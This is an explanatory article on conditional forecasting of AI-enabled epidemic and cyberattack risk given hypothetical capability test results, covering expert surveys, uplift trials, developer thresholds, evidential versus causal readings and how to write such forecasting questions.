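# Conditional Forecasting of AI Harm Given Hypothetical Capability Test Results

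## Capability tests, danger thresholds and conditional forecasts

Conditional forecasting of AI harm means asking people how likely a large-scale harm, such as an epidemic or major cyberattack, would be if an AI model achieved a stated result on a test of its capabilities. Most of these models are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A typical question is how likely people would be to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 if, by early 2026, a model matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, put questions of this form to biologists, biosecurity specialists and practised forecasters. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, the median expert put the probability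 of such an epidemic at 0.3% without assuming any test result, and at 1.5% if a model matched the virologists.

People ask such questions because the capability tests and thresholds that AI developers already use don't estimate how much more likely a harm has become. A capability test measures what a model can do, or can help people do. A capability threshold, written into a developer's safety policy, marks the level of capability at which the developer has to strengthen its safeguards or stop. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* starts from the observation that several companies regularly test their models for biological skills that a terrorist could misuse, but that an alarming result doesn't establish how much the overall risk of an attack has risen. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a capability is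 only the source of a risk. Whether harm follows also depends on who wants to attack, which targets they choose and what stands in their way. For example, a model that could coach a beginner through making a virus adds far more danger if hundreds of beginners are stuck on that step than if none are trying.

### What the tests measure

Question benchmarks are the cheapest kind of test, so testers can afford to repeat them on every new model. The tester marks the model's answers to a fixed set of questions and often compares the score with that of human specialists. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. In April 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched a group of top-performing virologists on it. But a benchmark only measures answers,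 and someone with the right answer can still fail to carry out the experiment in the lab.

Hands-on task suites make the model do the work itself. The standard cybersecurity exercise is "capture the flag", in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. On one such exercise, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). When scores climb this fast, a suite soon has no hard tasks left. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), policy director at the nonprofit evaluator METR, said his colleagues had spent months writing AI research tasks that would take a professional eight hours, and the models of the time already did about as well as the professionals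 did in their first two hours. He expected that developers would find it increasingly hard to argue that a model is safe because it fails some task.

A controlled trial measures how people perform with and without an AI model. The experimenter randomly assigns novices to one condition or the other, and the difference in their success rates is the uplift. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe such a trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. It was run by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked in a laboratory on tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus in human cells. One group had the internet. The other also had several LLMs from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity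 safeguards removed for the experiment. All three core tasks were completed by 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the LLM group, a difference that chance could easily explain. These percentages correspond to between eight and ten people in total, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

This result contrasts with that of the virology benchmark, where, within a few months of the lab trial, a model matched leading virologists on paper. In the lab, beginners got no measurable help. Both findings can be right because they concern different things, but a reader who saw only one would judge the danger very differently from a reader who saw only the other. Developers tend to run several kinds of test side by side. For biology alone, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety document published with the model) lists red-teaming by experts,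 who try to draw dangerous help out of the model, along with two uplift trials and a set of automated tests. Someone still has to judge from the combined results how dangerous the model is.

### What a capability threshold does

Painter calls a threshold policy an "if-then commitment". The company names in advance the capabilities it is not yet ready to handle and the safeguards it would need. For example, if a model can guide a novice through developing a biological weapon, it must reliably refuse such requests, and outsiders must be unable to steal its weights, the model's numerical parameters. If the safeguards are not ready, the company halts further development until they are.

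The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, concerns known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it when it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For models past that threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain protections that include automated filters on dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users exempt from the filters, continual searches for ways around the safeguards, and security controls. The policy also recommends, as an industry-wide standard, that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing the model.

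That standard describes a change in probability but doesn't give a number. Anthropic also doesn't fix the test result that would cross the threshold, and writes that it cannot yet say in highly specific detail, in advance, which evaluations will decide. Its staff judge the evidence instead. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon, but that it fell short of replacing the rare experts needed for a new one, which is a separate threshold. In a securities filing of November 10, 2026, which Zinner (2026) discusses in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic even declared its threshold for automated AI research met because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, and expressly not because of what it had observed in current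 models.

The US Federal Aviation Administration limits risk directly. Murray and colleagues note that it requires failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers set their thresholds on capabilities instead, so someone must estimate how much a capability adds to the risk. For events that have never happened, that estimate comes largely from human judgement.

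### Whom the forecasters are

Most studies ask both subject experts and generalist forecasters. The experts know laboratory work or computer networks, and which obstacles have stopped attackers so far. Williams and colleagues recruited 46 experts, including heads of molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks; 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The study also included 22 superforecasters, generalists invited for their accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and *Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) describes superforecasters as people who outperform 98% of the population at prediction.

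Experts may be too pessimistic, because people who worry about catastrophes in general are more likely to make a career of studying one. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes this argument and notes that respondents who were more afraid of one kind of catastrophe also tended to be more afraid of others that had no obvious connection with it. Superforecasters could be too optimistic, but the paper argues that they find out when their forecasts go wrong and correct themselves. Such feedback is less useful for rare disasters than for elections. A forecaster who gives an epidemic a 0.1% chance this year and one who gives it 1% will almost certainly both see a year without the epidemic, and neither will learn much from it.

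Active Site's trial offered a rare chance to check the groups' forecasts against a known answer. Before the results were in, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would finish the core tasks with and without LLMs. The median superforecaster said 8% without LLMs and 16% with them, the median virologist said 30% and 40%, and the biosecurity experts fell in between. The actual figures were 6.6% without LLMs and 5.2% with them. All three groups had expected the LLMs to help, and the virologists, who knew laboratory work best, were the least accurate. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, though the ordering held in more than three quarters of the researchers' resamplings. Predicting a trial is also easier than predicting an epidemic, which depends on motives, law enforcement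 and luck as well. It would therefore be rash to drop the experts on this evidence. If superforecasters and experts give similar answers, those answers are less likely to be the result of one group's bias. If they differ, the analyst learns how much the forecast depends on whom one asks.

### The probabilities and how they fit together

Write H for the harm, within a fixed period such as the year 2028. Write "pass" for the exact test result that the question tells the forecaster to assume, and "fail" for every other outcome. Four probabilities then matter:

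- P(H), the baseline forecast, is the forecaster's probability of the harm with nothing assumed about the test.
- P(H|pass), the conditional forecast, is the probability of the harm on the assumption that the model passes. The vertical bar reads "given".
- P(H|fail) is the probability of the harm on the assumption that it does not.
- P(pass) is the probability that the model passes.

The relative risk is P(H|pass) divided by P(H), and the absolute increase is P(H|pass) minus P(H). The two can give very different impressions of the same result. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a case in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and in which a study of the operational side of an attack also finds significant effects. It estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic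 caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, but calls this estimate highly uncertain. That is a sixfold relative risk and an absolute increase of half a percentage point. Given the size of such an epidemic, the report equates this increase to roughly 10,000 expected deaths a year.

A forecaster is not free to choose all four probabilities independently. The harm, if it comes, comes either in a world where the model has passed or in a world where it has failed, and adding up the two possibilities gives the law of total probability:

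P(H) = P(pass) × P(H|pass) + P(fail) × P(H|fail)

Because P(pass) and P(fail) add up to 1, the baseline is a weighted average of the two conditional forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives the model a 20% chance of passing, and puts the harm at 3% after a pass and 0.5% after a fail. Then

P(H) = 0.20 × 3% + 0.80 × 0.5% = 0.6% + 0.4% = 1%

It may help to picture 1,000 possible futures. The model passes in 200 of them, and the harm occurs in 6 of those. It fails in the other 800, and the harm occurs in 4. That makes 10 harmful futures in 1,000, or 1%. The relative risk is 3 and the absolute increase is 2 percentage points. (Epidemiologists usually divide by the risk in the unexposed group, here P(H|fail), which would give 6.)

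A forecaster's current risk estimate is the average of the estimates they would hold after a pass and after a fail, weighted by the chance of each result. So anyone who would raise their estimate after a pass must also expect to lower it after a fail. In the example, a fail should lower the forecaster's estimate from 1% to 0.5%. This drop is smaller than the rise after a pass because the forecaster expected a fail. The 20% chance of a rise of 2 percentage points balances the 80% chance of a drop of half a point.

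### Whether the test matters and when the model will pass it

Estimating P(H|pass) does not require predicting whether the model will pass, which is part of the appeal of conditional forecasts. Painter recommends if-then commitments because they avoid the dispute over how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive. A sceptic who thinks they are decades away can accept the same policy as someone who expects them next year, because the policy imposes no burden until a test comes back positive. People who disagree about when a model will pass can likewise agree on P(H|pass).

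The studies therefore include separate questions about timing. Williams and colleagues' participants mostly expected models to reach the capabilities in question between 2030 and 2040, and most did not expect the virology result until after 2030. o3 had reached it by April 2025. Their forecast of P(pass) was badly wrong, but that leaves open whether 1.5% was a sensible figure for the risk after a pass. Parry and colleagues also asked the two questions separately. Their respondents put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without. They predicted that the repeat would actually find a 7% success rate with LLMs, so the 0.7% is conditional on a result they thought unlikely.

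Forecasters' views on timing still affect the relative risk, however, because they change the baseline. Suppose two forecasters both put the risk of harm at 3% after a pass and 0.5% after a fail, but the first gives the model a 5% chance of passing and the second gives it 60%. By the law of total probability, their baselines are about 0.6% and 2%, so the relative risk is 4.8 for the first and 1.5 for the second. A low relative risk can therefore come from someone who thinks the test is unimportant, or from someone who thinks it is important but already expects the model to pass. Researchers need P(pass) to distinguish between these cases, so they have to ask forecasters for it too.

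## What a conditional question asks and how to write one

A forecaster can read "if a model passes" in two ways. On the evidential reading, the forecaster imagines learning that a model has passed and updates every belief this affects, including how fast AI is advancing and what other models can probably do. This gives the conditional forecast, P(H|pass). On the causal reading, the forecaster imagines that a model has gained the tested ability while everything else stays as they currently expect. Statisticians write this answer as P(H|do(pass)), where "do" marks a condition that someone imposes rather than observes.

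The causal reading has to be about the model's ability, because a score doesn't cause harm by itself. If a benchmark's answers leaked into a model's training data, the model could pass without being any more useful to an attacker. To "impose a pass" therefore means to give the model the skill that the testers want to measure.

### A skill that causes no harm

Take a skill that doesn't help attackers, such as solving chess problems, and let the harm be a major cyberattack within the next few years. A forecaster gives fast AI progress a 30% chance and slow progress 70%. Under fast progress a model has an 80% chance of passing the chess test, and under slow progress 10%. The chance of the attack is 1% under fast progress, because attackers then have better models for writing malicious code, and 0.2% under slow progress. Whether any model is good at chess makes no difference to it. In 100,000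 possible futures, the numbers come out like this:

| | Futures | Model passes | Attack occurs | Model passes and attack occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 30,000 | 24,000 | 300 | 240 |
| Slow progress | 70,000 | 7,000 | 140 | 14 |
| Total | 100,000 | 31,000 | 440 | 254 |

The attack occurs in 440 of the 100,000 futures, so P(H) is 0.44%. It occurs in 254 of the 31,000 futures with a pass, so P(H|pass) is about 0.82% and the relative risk is about 1.9. A forecaster who reported these figures would be correct. Seeing a pass raises the chance that progress is fast from 30% to 77%, and the attack is more likely when progress is fast. Epidemiologists call this confounding. A common cause, here the pace of AI progress, makes two things correlated although neither affects the other.

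For the causal answer, the forecaster weights fast and slow progress as they did before hearing about any test. If pace is the only common cause, then

P(H|do(pass)) = P(fast) × P(H|pass, fast) + P(slow) × P(H|pass, slow) = 0.30 × 1% + 0.70 × 0.2% = 0.44%

This equals the baseline, so the relative risk is 1 on the causal reading. The evidential answer is an average of the same two risks, but with weights of 77% and 23%.

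A second forecaster might think that the pace of progress is irrelevant and that the tested skill itself is dangerous. This forecaster also sees a 31% chance that a model will pass. They put the probability of the attack at 0.82% if a model passes and 0.27% if none does, whatever the pace, which makes their baseline 0.44%. All four probabilities match the first forecaster's, so nobody could tell the two apart from these numbers alone. But if developers could keep the skill out of their models, the second forecaster would expect the risk to fall to 0.27%, while the first would expect it to stay at 0.44%.

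AI experts think the risk of catastrophe depends on the pace of progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated the chance, by 2050, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 1% if AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and 5% if by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the same fivefold gap as in the chess example. If models are much more likely to pass a test under rapid progress, experts with these views should raise their estimate of catastrophe after a pass, whatever the test measures.

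The researcher can reduce the problem by asking the conditional question twice, once assuming fast progress and once assuming slow. The first forecaster would answer 1% for fast progress and 0.2% for slow, with or without a pass, which would show that the chess test adds nothing to the forecast. The second would answer 0.82% with a pass and 0.27% without one, at either pace. This only deals with common causes the researcher has thought of.

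The right reading depends on how the answer will be used. A health ministry deciding how much vaccine to stockpile after a pass needs the evidential figure, since why the risk is higher doesn't matter to it. A developer who wants to know how much safer the world would be without the skill needs the causal figure.

### The dispute over conditional markets

The same distinction is behind a long argument about futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to base decisions on conditional prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price estimates the event's probability. A conditional market works the same way but refunds every trade unless a stated condition is met. A board considering whether to replace its chief executive could run one market on the company's share price if she leaves and another on the price if she stays, then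 choose the option with the higher predicted price.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that this can't work as it stands, because the markets estimate P(A|B) and the board needs P(A|do(B)). For example, people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself helps only a little. Dynomight expects the same problem in a market on nuclear war conditional on the US president enforcing a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would account for the risk that American and Russian forces would clash. They would also infer that a president who did this was inclined to take other risks, and that part of the price has nothing to do with the no-fly zone. The blogger Anders_H had already made the point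 in 2015, in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, using an invented case in which whether Kim Jong-un still leads North Korea affects both who wins a US election and whether the US suffers a nuclear attack.

The board can't escape the problem by promising to do whatever the markets recommend, as Dynomight shows with an example of two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads. The organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund the trades on the other. Coin A is the better one to flip. But suppose traders expect somebody to find out which kind coin B is before the market closes. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organisers will flip it and its buyers will collect $1. If it always lands tails,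 its price will collapse and its buyers will get their money back. So a buyer can safely pay almost $1 for a contract on coin B, while a contract on coin A is worth 60 cents.

Dynomight also proves that no other payout rule would get traders to bid their true beliefs, as long as the market refunds trades whenever the final price is too low. With these refunds, a trader's profit depends only on the futures in which the trade is not refunded. Two traders who agree about those futures will bid the same amount, even if they disagree about what would have happened in the futures with a refund.

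Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, concedes that the prices in the coin examples are badly biased. He quotes Dynomight's account of a real market that Bolton Bailey ran with this setup. Traders priced coin B far above coin A, though the prices were right by the close, after a planned announcement of which kind coin B was. Hanson attributes the bias to new information that comes out after traders set a price and is then used to make the decision. He would let insiders trade, so that prices include what the decision-makers know, and announce each decision just before it happens. If nobody knows when the decision will be made, he would hold a market before each possible date and include "wait" among the options. In another post, *Decision Selection Bias*, he suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the market would have approved. A random rejection gives no information about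 the world, so the conditional and causal answers agree among those cases. A reader pointed out that the market would then have to be conditional on the rejection being random.

A commenter on Dynomight's post made a narrower objection, that traders will overpay for a contract only while they expect a refund if it turns out to be bad. They will stop if their own bids might push a bad option into first place, because they could then lose money. On this view, the market could still pick the best option even when its prices for the others are wrong.

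Neither side disputes that conditional and causal answers can differ when the decision depends on something the traders didn't know. Hanson's remedies are meant to prevent that dependence. They suit an organisation that controls when and how it decides, but they are of little use for capability tests, because a pass isn't a decision and nobody can assign capabilities at random. A year or more of AI news may also come between the forecast and the test. A researcher can copy part of Hanson's approach by asking shortly before the test, when forecasters know more. For example, a forecaster who already knew that progress was fast would put the cyberattack at 1% before the chess test and still at 1% after a pass. Dynomight advises running more conditional markets and treating their prices as sceptically as any other observational statistics, which seems right for conditional forecasts of AI harm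 too.

### What the question has to fix

Forecasters who agree on the evidential reading can still picture very different events if a question names a test without saying how it is run or what counts as passing. Cybench, for example, is a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, most of them rated by how long the fastest human team took. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of results on it. When the benchmark's creators ran eight models without guidance, none solved a task rated above 11 minutes. When the UK's AI Security Institute ran five models, including some of the same ones, inside custom software, all five solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks rated up to 32 minutes. So whether a model "can solve a 30-minute task" may depend on who sets up the test. The pass mark also needs to be specific.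 In the virology question, the model had to match the best of five teams of virologists. A forecaster who remembers only "matches virologists" may think of an average virologist, which is a much lower standard.

A question should also state how often the model has to succeed. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. One forecaster would count this as a pass, and another, who expects the model to succeed almost every time, would not. In the Cybench workshop, the question to the experts used "can solve" where the method description used "reliably solve". How much the difference matters depends on the harm. A hacker finds out at once whether an exploit works, so one good attempt in 20 may be enough, but a novice in a laboratory may have no way of telling which of 20 pieces of advice is right.

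The date of the pass is easy to get wrong because a test result has at least two dates: when a model first had the ability and when somebody measured it. The two published summaries of the biology study by Williams and colleagues word this date differently. A chart caption in the Forecasting Research Institute's memo gives the risk of an epidemic in 2028 if certain results "were achieved" in the first quarter of 2026. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* states the condition under the same chart as whether the evaluation "were performed" in that quarter. Someone who reads "achieved" will probably imagine a new ability, which attackers would have about two years to exploit before 2028, whereas "performed" allows for an ability that attackers have already had for a year.

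An earlier pass is also stronger evidence of fast progress. In the chess example, suppose an earlier deadline cuts the chance of a pass from 80% to 40% under fast progress and from 10% to 1% under slow progress. P(H|pass) then rises from 0.82% to 0.96%, though chess is as harmless as before. Once a model has passed, the question is no longer useful, because a forecaster who knows about the pass has already included it in the baseline.

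Questions also often omit who can use the model. A developer might keep the model that passes inside the company, sell it to vetted customers or publish its weights for anyone to download. Murray and colleagues told their experts to assume that the attacker had access, either by getting round the model's safeguards or by having its weights, and to estimate only the chance of success after that. For example, an expert might think that a criminal group has a 25% chance of creating working malware without an LLM and a 50% chance with one, but that only one group in five could get access. With access assumed, the expert would answer 50%. If the question did not specify access, the same expert would answer 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 25% = 30%. Access can also change after release. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on June 12, 2026, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to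 two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

Safeguards can matter as much as the capability. When Williams and colleagues' experts assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, their median estimate of the risk of an epidemic was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. If a question doesn't mention safeguards, forecasters have to guess them, and those who expect an alarming test result to frighten governments into action will give lower estimates than those who think governments are slow. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* deals with this by giving its estimates "absent further mitigations". This isolates the capability's effect, but it may describe a world that nobody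 expects, which would make the answer a poor forecast of what will happen after a model passes the test.

Finally, the question needs to specify the harm's size, period and cause. A risk of 0.3% a year amounts to about 3% over ten years, so a forecaster who misses the word "annual" can be wrong by a factor of ten. Causes are harder to define. Parry and colleagues asked about "human-caused" outbreaks, including laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases. They counted an outbreak if it caused either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* counts only epidemics started deliberately by individuals or very small groups. Its baseline of 0.15% a year is therefore compatible with the 0.3% that Parry and colleagues' median forecaster gave for 2028.

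A broad definition of the cause can also hide a large effect. Suppose the baseline risk is 0.3%, with 0.2 points from accidents in professional laboratories and 0.1 points from deliberate attacks. Better coaching for novices would hardly affect the accidents. If a pass quadruples the risk of an attack, the total risk rises from 0.3% to 0.6%. A reader who sees a relative risk of 2 could easily conclude that attacks have become twice as likely.

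The condition and the harm must not overlap either. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) advises ruling out conditions that share measurement criteria with the outcome. If the condition were "AI helps a terrorist start a deadly outbreak" and the harm were "an epidemic with AI involvement", meeting the condition would raise the probability of the harm partly by definition.

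All this makes questions long and narrow. A template quoted in a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* has slots for the attacker, the technique, the target and the hardest Cybench task that the attacker's LLM can solve. A reader in that discussion wondered whether it would be better to show experts a new model, list everything it can do and ask directly for the annual risk. This may well produce better estimates for an existing model, since the experts can consider abilities that no single test covers. But it can't be done for a model that nobody has built yet, and the answer wouldn't show how much any one test result contributed to the estimate.

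### One pass mark or several

With a single pass mark, the forecaster has to average over every result that would count as a pass. If the condition is that "at least 25%" of novices succeed in a laboratory trial, one person may think of results just above 25% while another allows for 60%. A graded series avoids this by asking about several specific results. Parry and colleagues used one for the repeat of Active Site's trial. The median forecaster put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.3% if 5% of the novices with LLMs succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. These answers form a risk curve when plotted against the trial result.

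A question with a single pass mark can combine scores that imply different risks. Suppose a forecaster agrees with all three figures above and thinks a result of at least 25% has a three in four chance of being 25% and a one in four chance of being 50%. They should answer 0.75 × 0.7% + 0.25 × 1.3% = 0.85% if the question specifies "at least 25%", and 0.7% if it specifies exactly 25%. The gap would be larger if they thought very high scores were likely, as they might in a field where models improve quickly.

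A series of questions takes more of the forecasters' time, and they may give steadily rising answers just because they see the questions side by side. A researcher can test for this by randomly assigning different results to different forecasters, though that requires a larger sample. If a survey has room for only one question, "between 20% and 30%" is clearer than "at least 20%".

### Conditions joined by "and" or "or"

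The main condition in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines the 10-point rise in the share of science graduates who can synthesise a pathogen with an expert panel's judgement that AI helps to create "satisfactory" plans for an attack. Joining the two requirements makes sense because a terrorist needs both laboratory skill and a workable plan. But the estimate for the pair doesn't show how much risk comes from either alone, so readers couldn't use the estimate if a model met only the first requirement. Researchers who expect such mixed results need to ask about each requirement separately as well as together.

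Conditions joined by "or" have a different weakness, which is that the answer mostly reflects whichever event the forecaster finds most likely. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study that used expert interviews to find events that would change the experts' minds about AI risk, included a "warning shot" question that any of five events could satisfy. One was AI systems freezing assets that affect at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year, and another was AI systems limiting internet access for more than 10% of the population for at least three months. To see the problem, suppose a mild event has a 20% chance and implies a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a severe event has a 1% chance and implies a 10% risk. If the two can't both happen, the risk given "either" is (0.20 × 1% + 0.01 × 10%) / 0.21, or about 1.4%, which is close to the risk given the mild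 event and far below the risk given the severe one.

Negating a condition that has two parts can create an "or" that is easy to miss. The answer to another of McCaslin and colleagues' questions, as they summarise it, is yes if by 2070 no AI system both has general, human-like abilities and meets certain standards of alignment, meaning roughly that it does what its makers intend. The answer would be yes if powerful systems existed but were all badly aligned. It would also be yes if nobody had built a powerful system, which most people who worry about AI would find reassuring. A forecaster's answer depends heavily on which of these cases they have in mind. The fix is to assume in the question that powerful systems exist and ask only about their alignment.

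### Asking for the other probabilities

Researchers should ask for the other three probabilities in the same session as P(H|pass). Molly describes someone who first gives an event a 10% chance. The person then estimates how likely a related development is, and how likely the event would be with and without it. These estimates imply a 13% chance. Molly considers the mismatch informative because it suggests that thinking about the condition changed the person's mind.

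P(pass) also helps to catch misunderstandings. If a forecaster gives a 2% chance to a result that a model achieved last month, they have either misread the condition or missed the news, so their conditional forecast needs checking. But P(pass) is ambiguous when nobody has promised to run the test. A forecaster may answer 10% because they expect models to do badly, or because they expect models to do well but doubt that anyone will pay for another eight-week trial. The simplest solution is to assume in every question, including the baseline, that the test takes place. This also reduces the number of questions that researchers must later annul because no result came in.

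### Repairing a question

Forecasters could interpret almost every word of this question differently: "If AI becomes able to help people make bioweapons, how likely is a catastrophe?" Some will think AI can already help and give their baseline forecast. Others will imagine an AI that designs new diseases.

The first repair is to replace "able to help" with a test and a result. The test could be a repeat of Active Site's trial, with the same tasks and the same number of novices. The pass condition could be that 20% to 30% of the LLM group complete all three core tasks, against 3% to 8% of the internet-only group. The internet-only figure is needed because if both groups reached 25%, the trial would show that the novices were unusually good, not that the LLMs had helped. Using a group's success rate also addresses reliability, since one lucky novice can't produce it.

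The question also needs dates. For example, the trial could use models on sale on July 1, 2027, with results published by the end of that year, and the harm could be an epidemic that begins in 2029. That would give attackers at least a year to use the ability.

The question must also specify how the models in the trial relate to those that attackers could use. Active Site removed the biosecurity safeguards from some of the models in its trial, but ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. The repaired question can therefore specify that the trial uses versions without safeguards, that anyone with a paid account can use the same models with safeguards, and that neither these safeguards nor the rules on buying synthetic DNA change before the end of 2029. A researcher who wants to know what will actually happen after a pass should leave out that last assumption and ask forecasters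 to account for any response they expect.

"Catastrophe" becomes at least 100,000 deaths within twelve months of the first case. Because the concern is bioweapons, the epidemic should count only if someone released the pathogen deliberately. That may be hard to establish, so the question needs a judge and a deadline. Last, the wording should make clear which reading it intends. The result might look like this:

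> Assume that a research group repeats Active Site's 2025 trial with the same tasks and number of novices. The group uses LLMs on sale on July 1, 2027, but in versions without biosecurity safeguards. By December 31, 2027, it reports that 20% to 30% of novices with LLMs completed all three core tasks, compared with 3% to 8% of novices with only the internet. Assume also that until the end of 2029, anyone with a paid account can use these LLMs with their July 2027 safeguards, and the rules on buying synthetic DNA stay the same. Take into account anything this result would tell you about AI or the world. What is the probability that an epidemic beginning in 2029 kills at least 100,000 people within twelve months of the first case, and that by the end of 2031 a panel of five named epidemiologists judges it more likely than not that someone released the pathogen on purpose?

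For the causal version, the researcher replaces the sentence about taking everything into account with one such as "Assume that these LLMs have unusually good laboratory skills for their time, and that AI is otherwise as advanced as you would have expected without this result." Suppose a forecaster's baseline is 0.4%, and they answer 1% to the first version and 0.5% to the causal one. The laboratory skills themselves then account for 0.1 percentage points of the 0.6-point increase, and the rest comes from what the forecaster infers about the world from the result.

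The same text can then be reused for a series of questions that put the LLM group's figure in different bands: under 10%, 10% to 20%, 20% to 30%, and over 30%. The internet-only figure has to stay the same in every question, or forecasters will be responding to two changes at once. The researcher also asks how likely each band is if the trial takes place, and what the risk would be if the trial took place but the forecaster didn't know the result. It helps to ask a few people to explain the question in their own words before sending it out, since Murray and colleagues learned only after their workshop that two experts had misread their question.

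## How much experts say biological test results would raise epidemic risk

In July 2025, a biology study by Bridget Williams and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute came out. The institute calls it the largest ever study of expert views on how LLMs might enable the use of bioweapons. In the study, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. They then estimated the risk for 2028 in thirteen scenarios where LLMs had reached some capability, with the test results dated to the first quarter of 2026. According to TIME, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, so respondents had to imagine a result about a year away and a harm about two years after that.

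The experts included members of an engineering biology consortium and people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and more than three quarters held a doctorate. The superforecasters gave similar answers, so the higher estimates can't be explained by the experts' worry about biological threats, even if people who attend such workshops are unusually worried.

### The median answers

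The median expert put the risk of an epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an LLM matched the best virology team. Several other capabilities led to the same 1.5% estimate. An epidemic counts only if it kills more than 100,000 people, so the extra 1.2 percentage points amount to at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year.

TIME described the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% as a fivefold increase. That is the ratio of the two medians, and a typical expert's own relative risk could be quite different. Suppose three experts give baselines of 0.1%, 0.3% and 2%, and conditional forecasts of 0.2%, 1.5% and 2%. The medians are 0.3% and 1.5%, as in the study, but the experts' relative risks are 2, 5 and 1, with a median of 2. To find out how much a typical expert would change their forecast, a researcher has to calculate each expert's ratio before taking the median.

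The magazine also attributed the figures to the "average" respondent. For risks this small, an average and a median can differ greatly. If one of 46 experts answered 20%, that answer would add more than 0.4 percentage points to the average, which is more than the median baseline, but would hardly change the median.

The error bars in the institute's charts mark the 95% confidence interval for the median, which shows how much the median might change with a different sample of experts. A larger panel would shrink the bars even if the experts disagreed as much as before, so they don't show how widely the experts disagreed. Disagreement on this subject can be wide. In the separate panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed about Active Site's laboratory trial, the median baseline was also 0.3%, for a slightly different definition of the harm, but a quarter of the respondents said 0.005% or less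 and another quarter said 1% or more.

### What the virology test measures

The full Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a recent language model, therefore treats the score as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

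The argument linking such a test to epidemics is that an AI that does well on it could help people who currently fail. Biologists have long been able to modify viruses, but their experiments often go wrong, and an amateur has no experienced colleague to ask. Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist who co-wrote both the test and the forecasting study, told TIME that people who study the threat have long seen troubleshooting as a significant bottleneck for terrorist groups. With AI, he said, the expertise "could become accessible to many, many more people." A forecaster who accepts this still has to judge how many amateurs would describe their problem accurately, recognise a good answer and have the manual skill to act on it.

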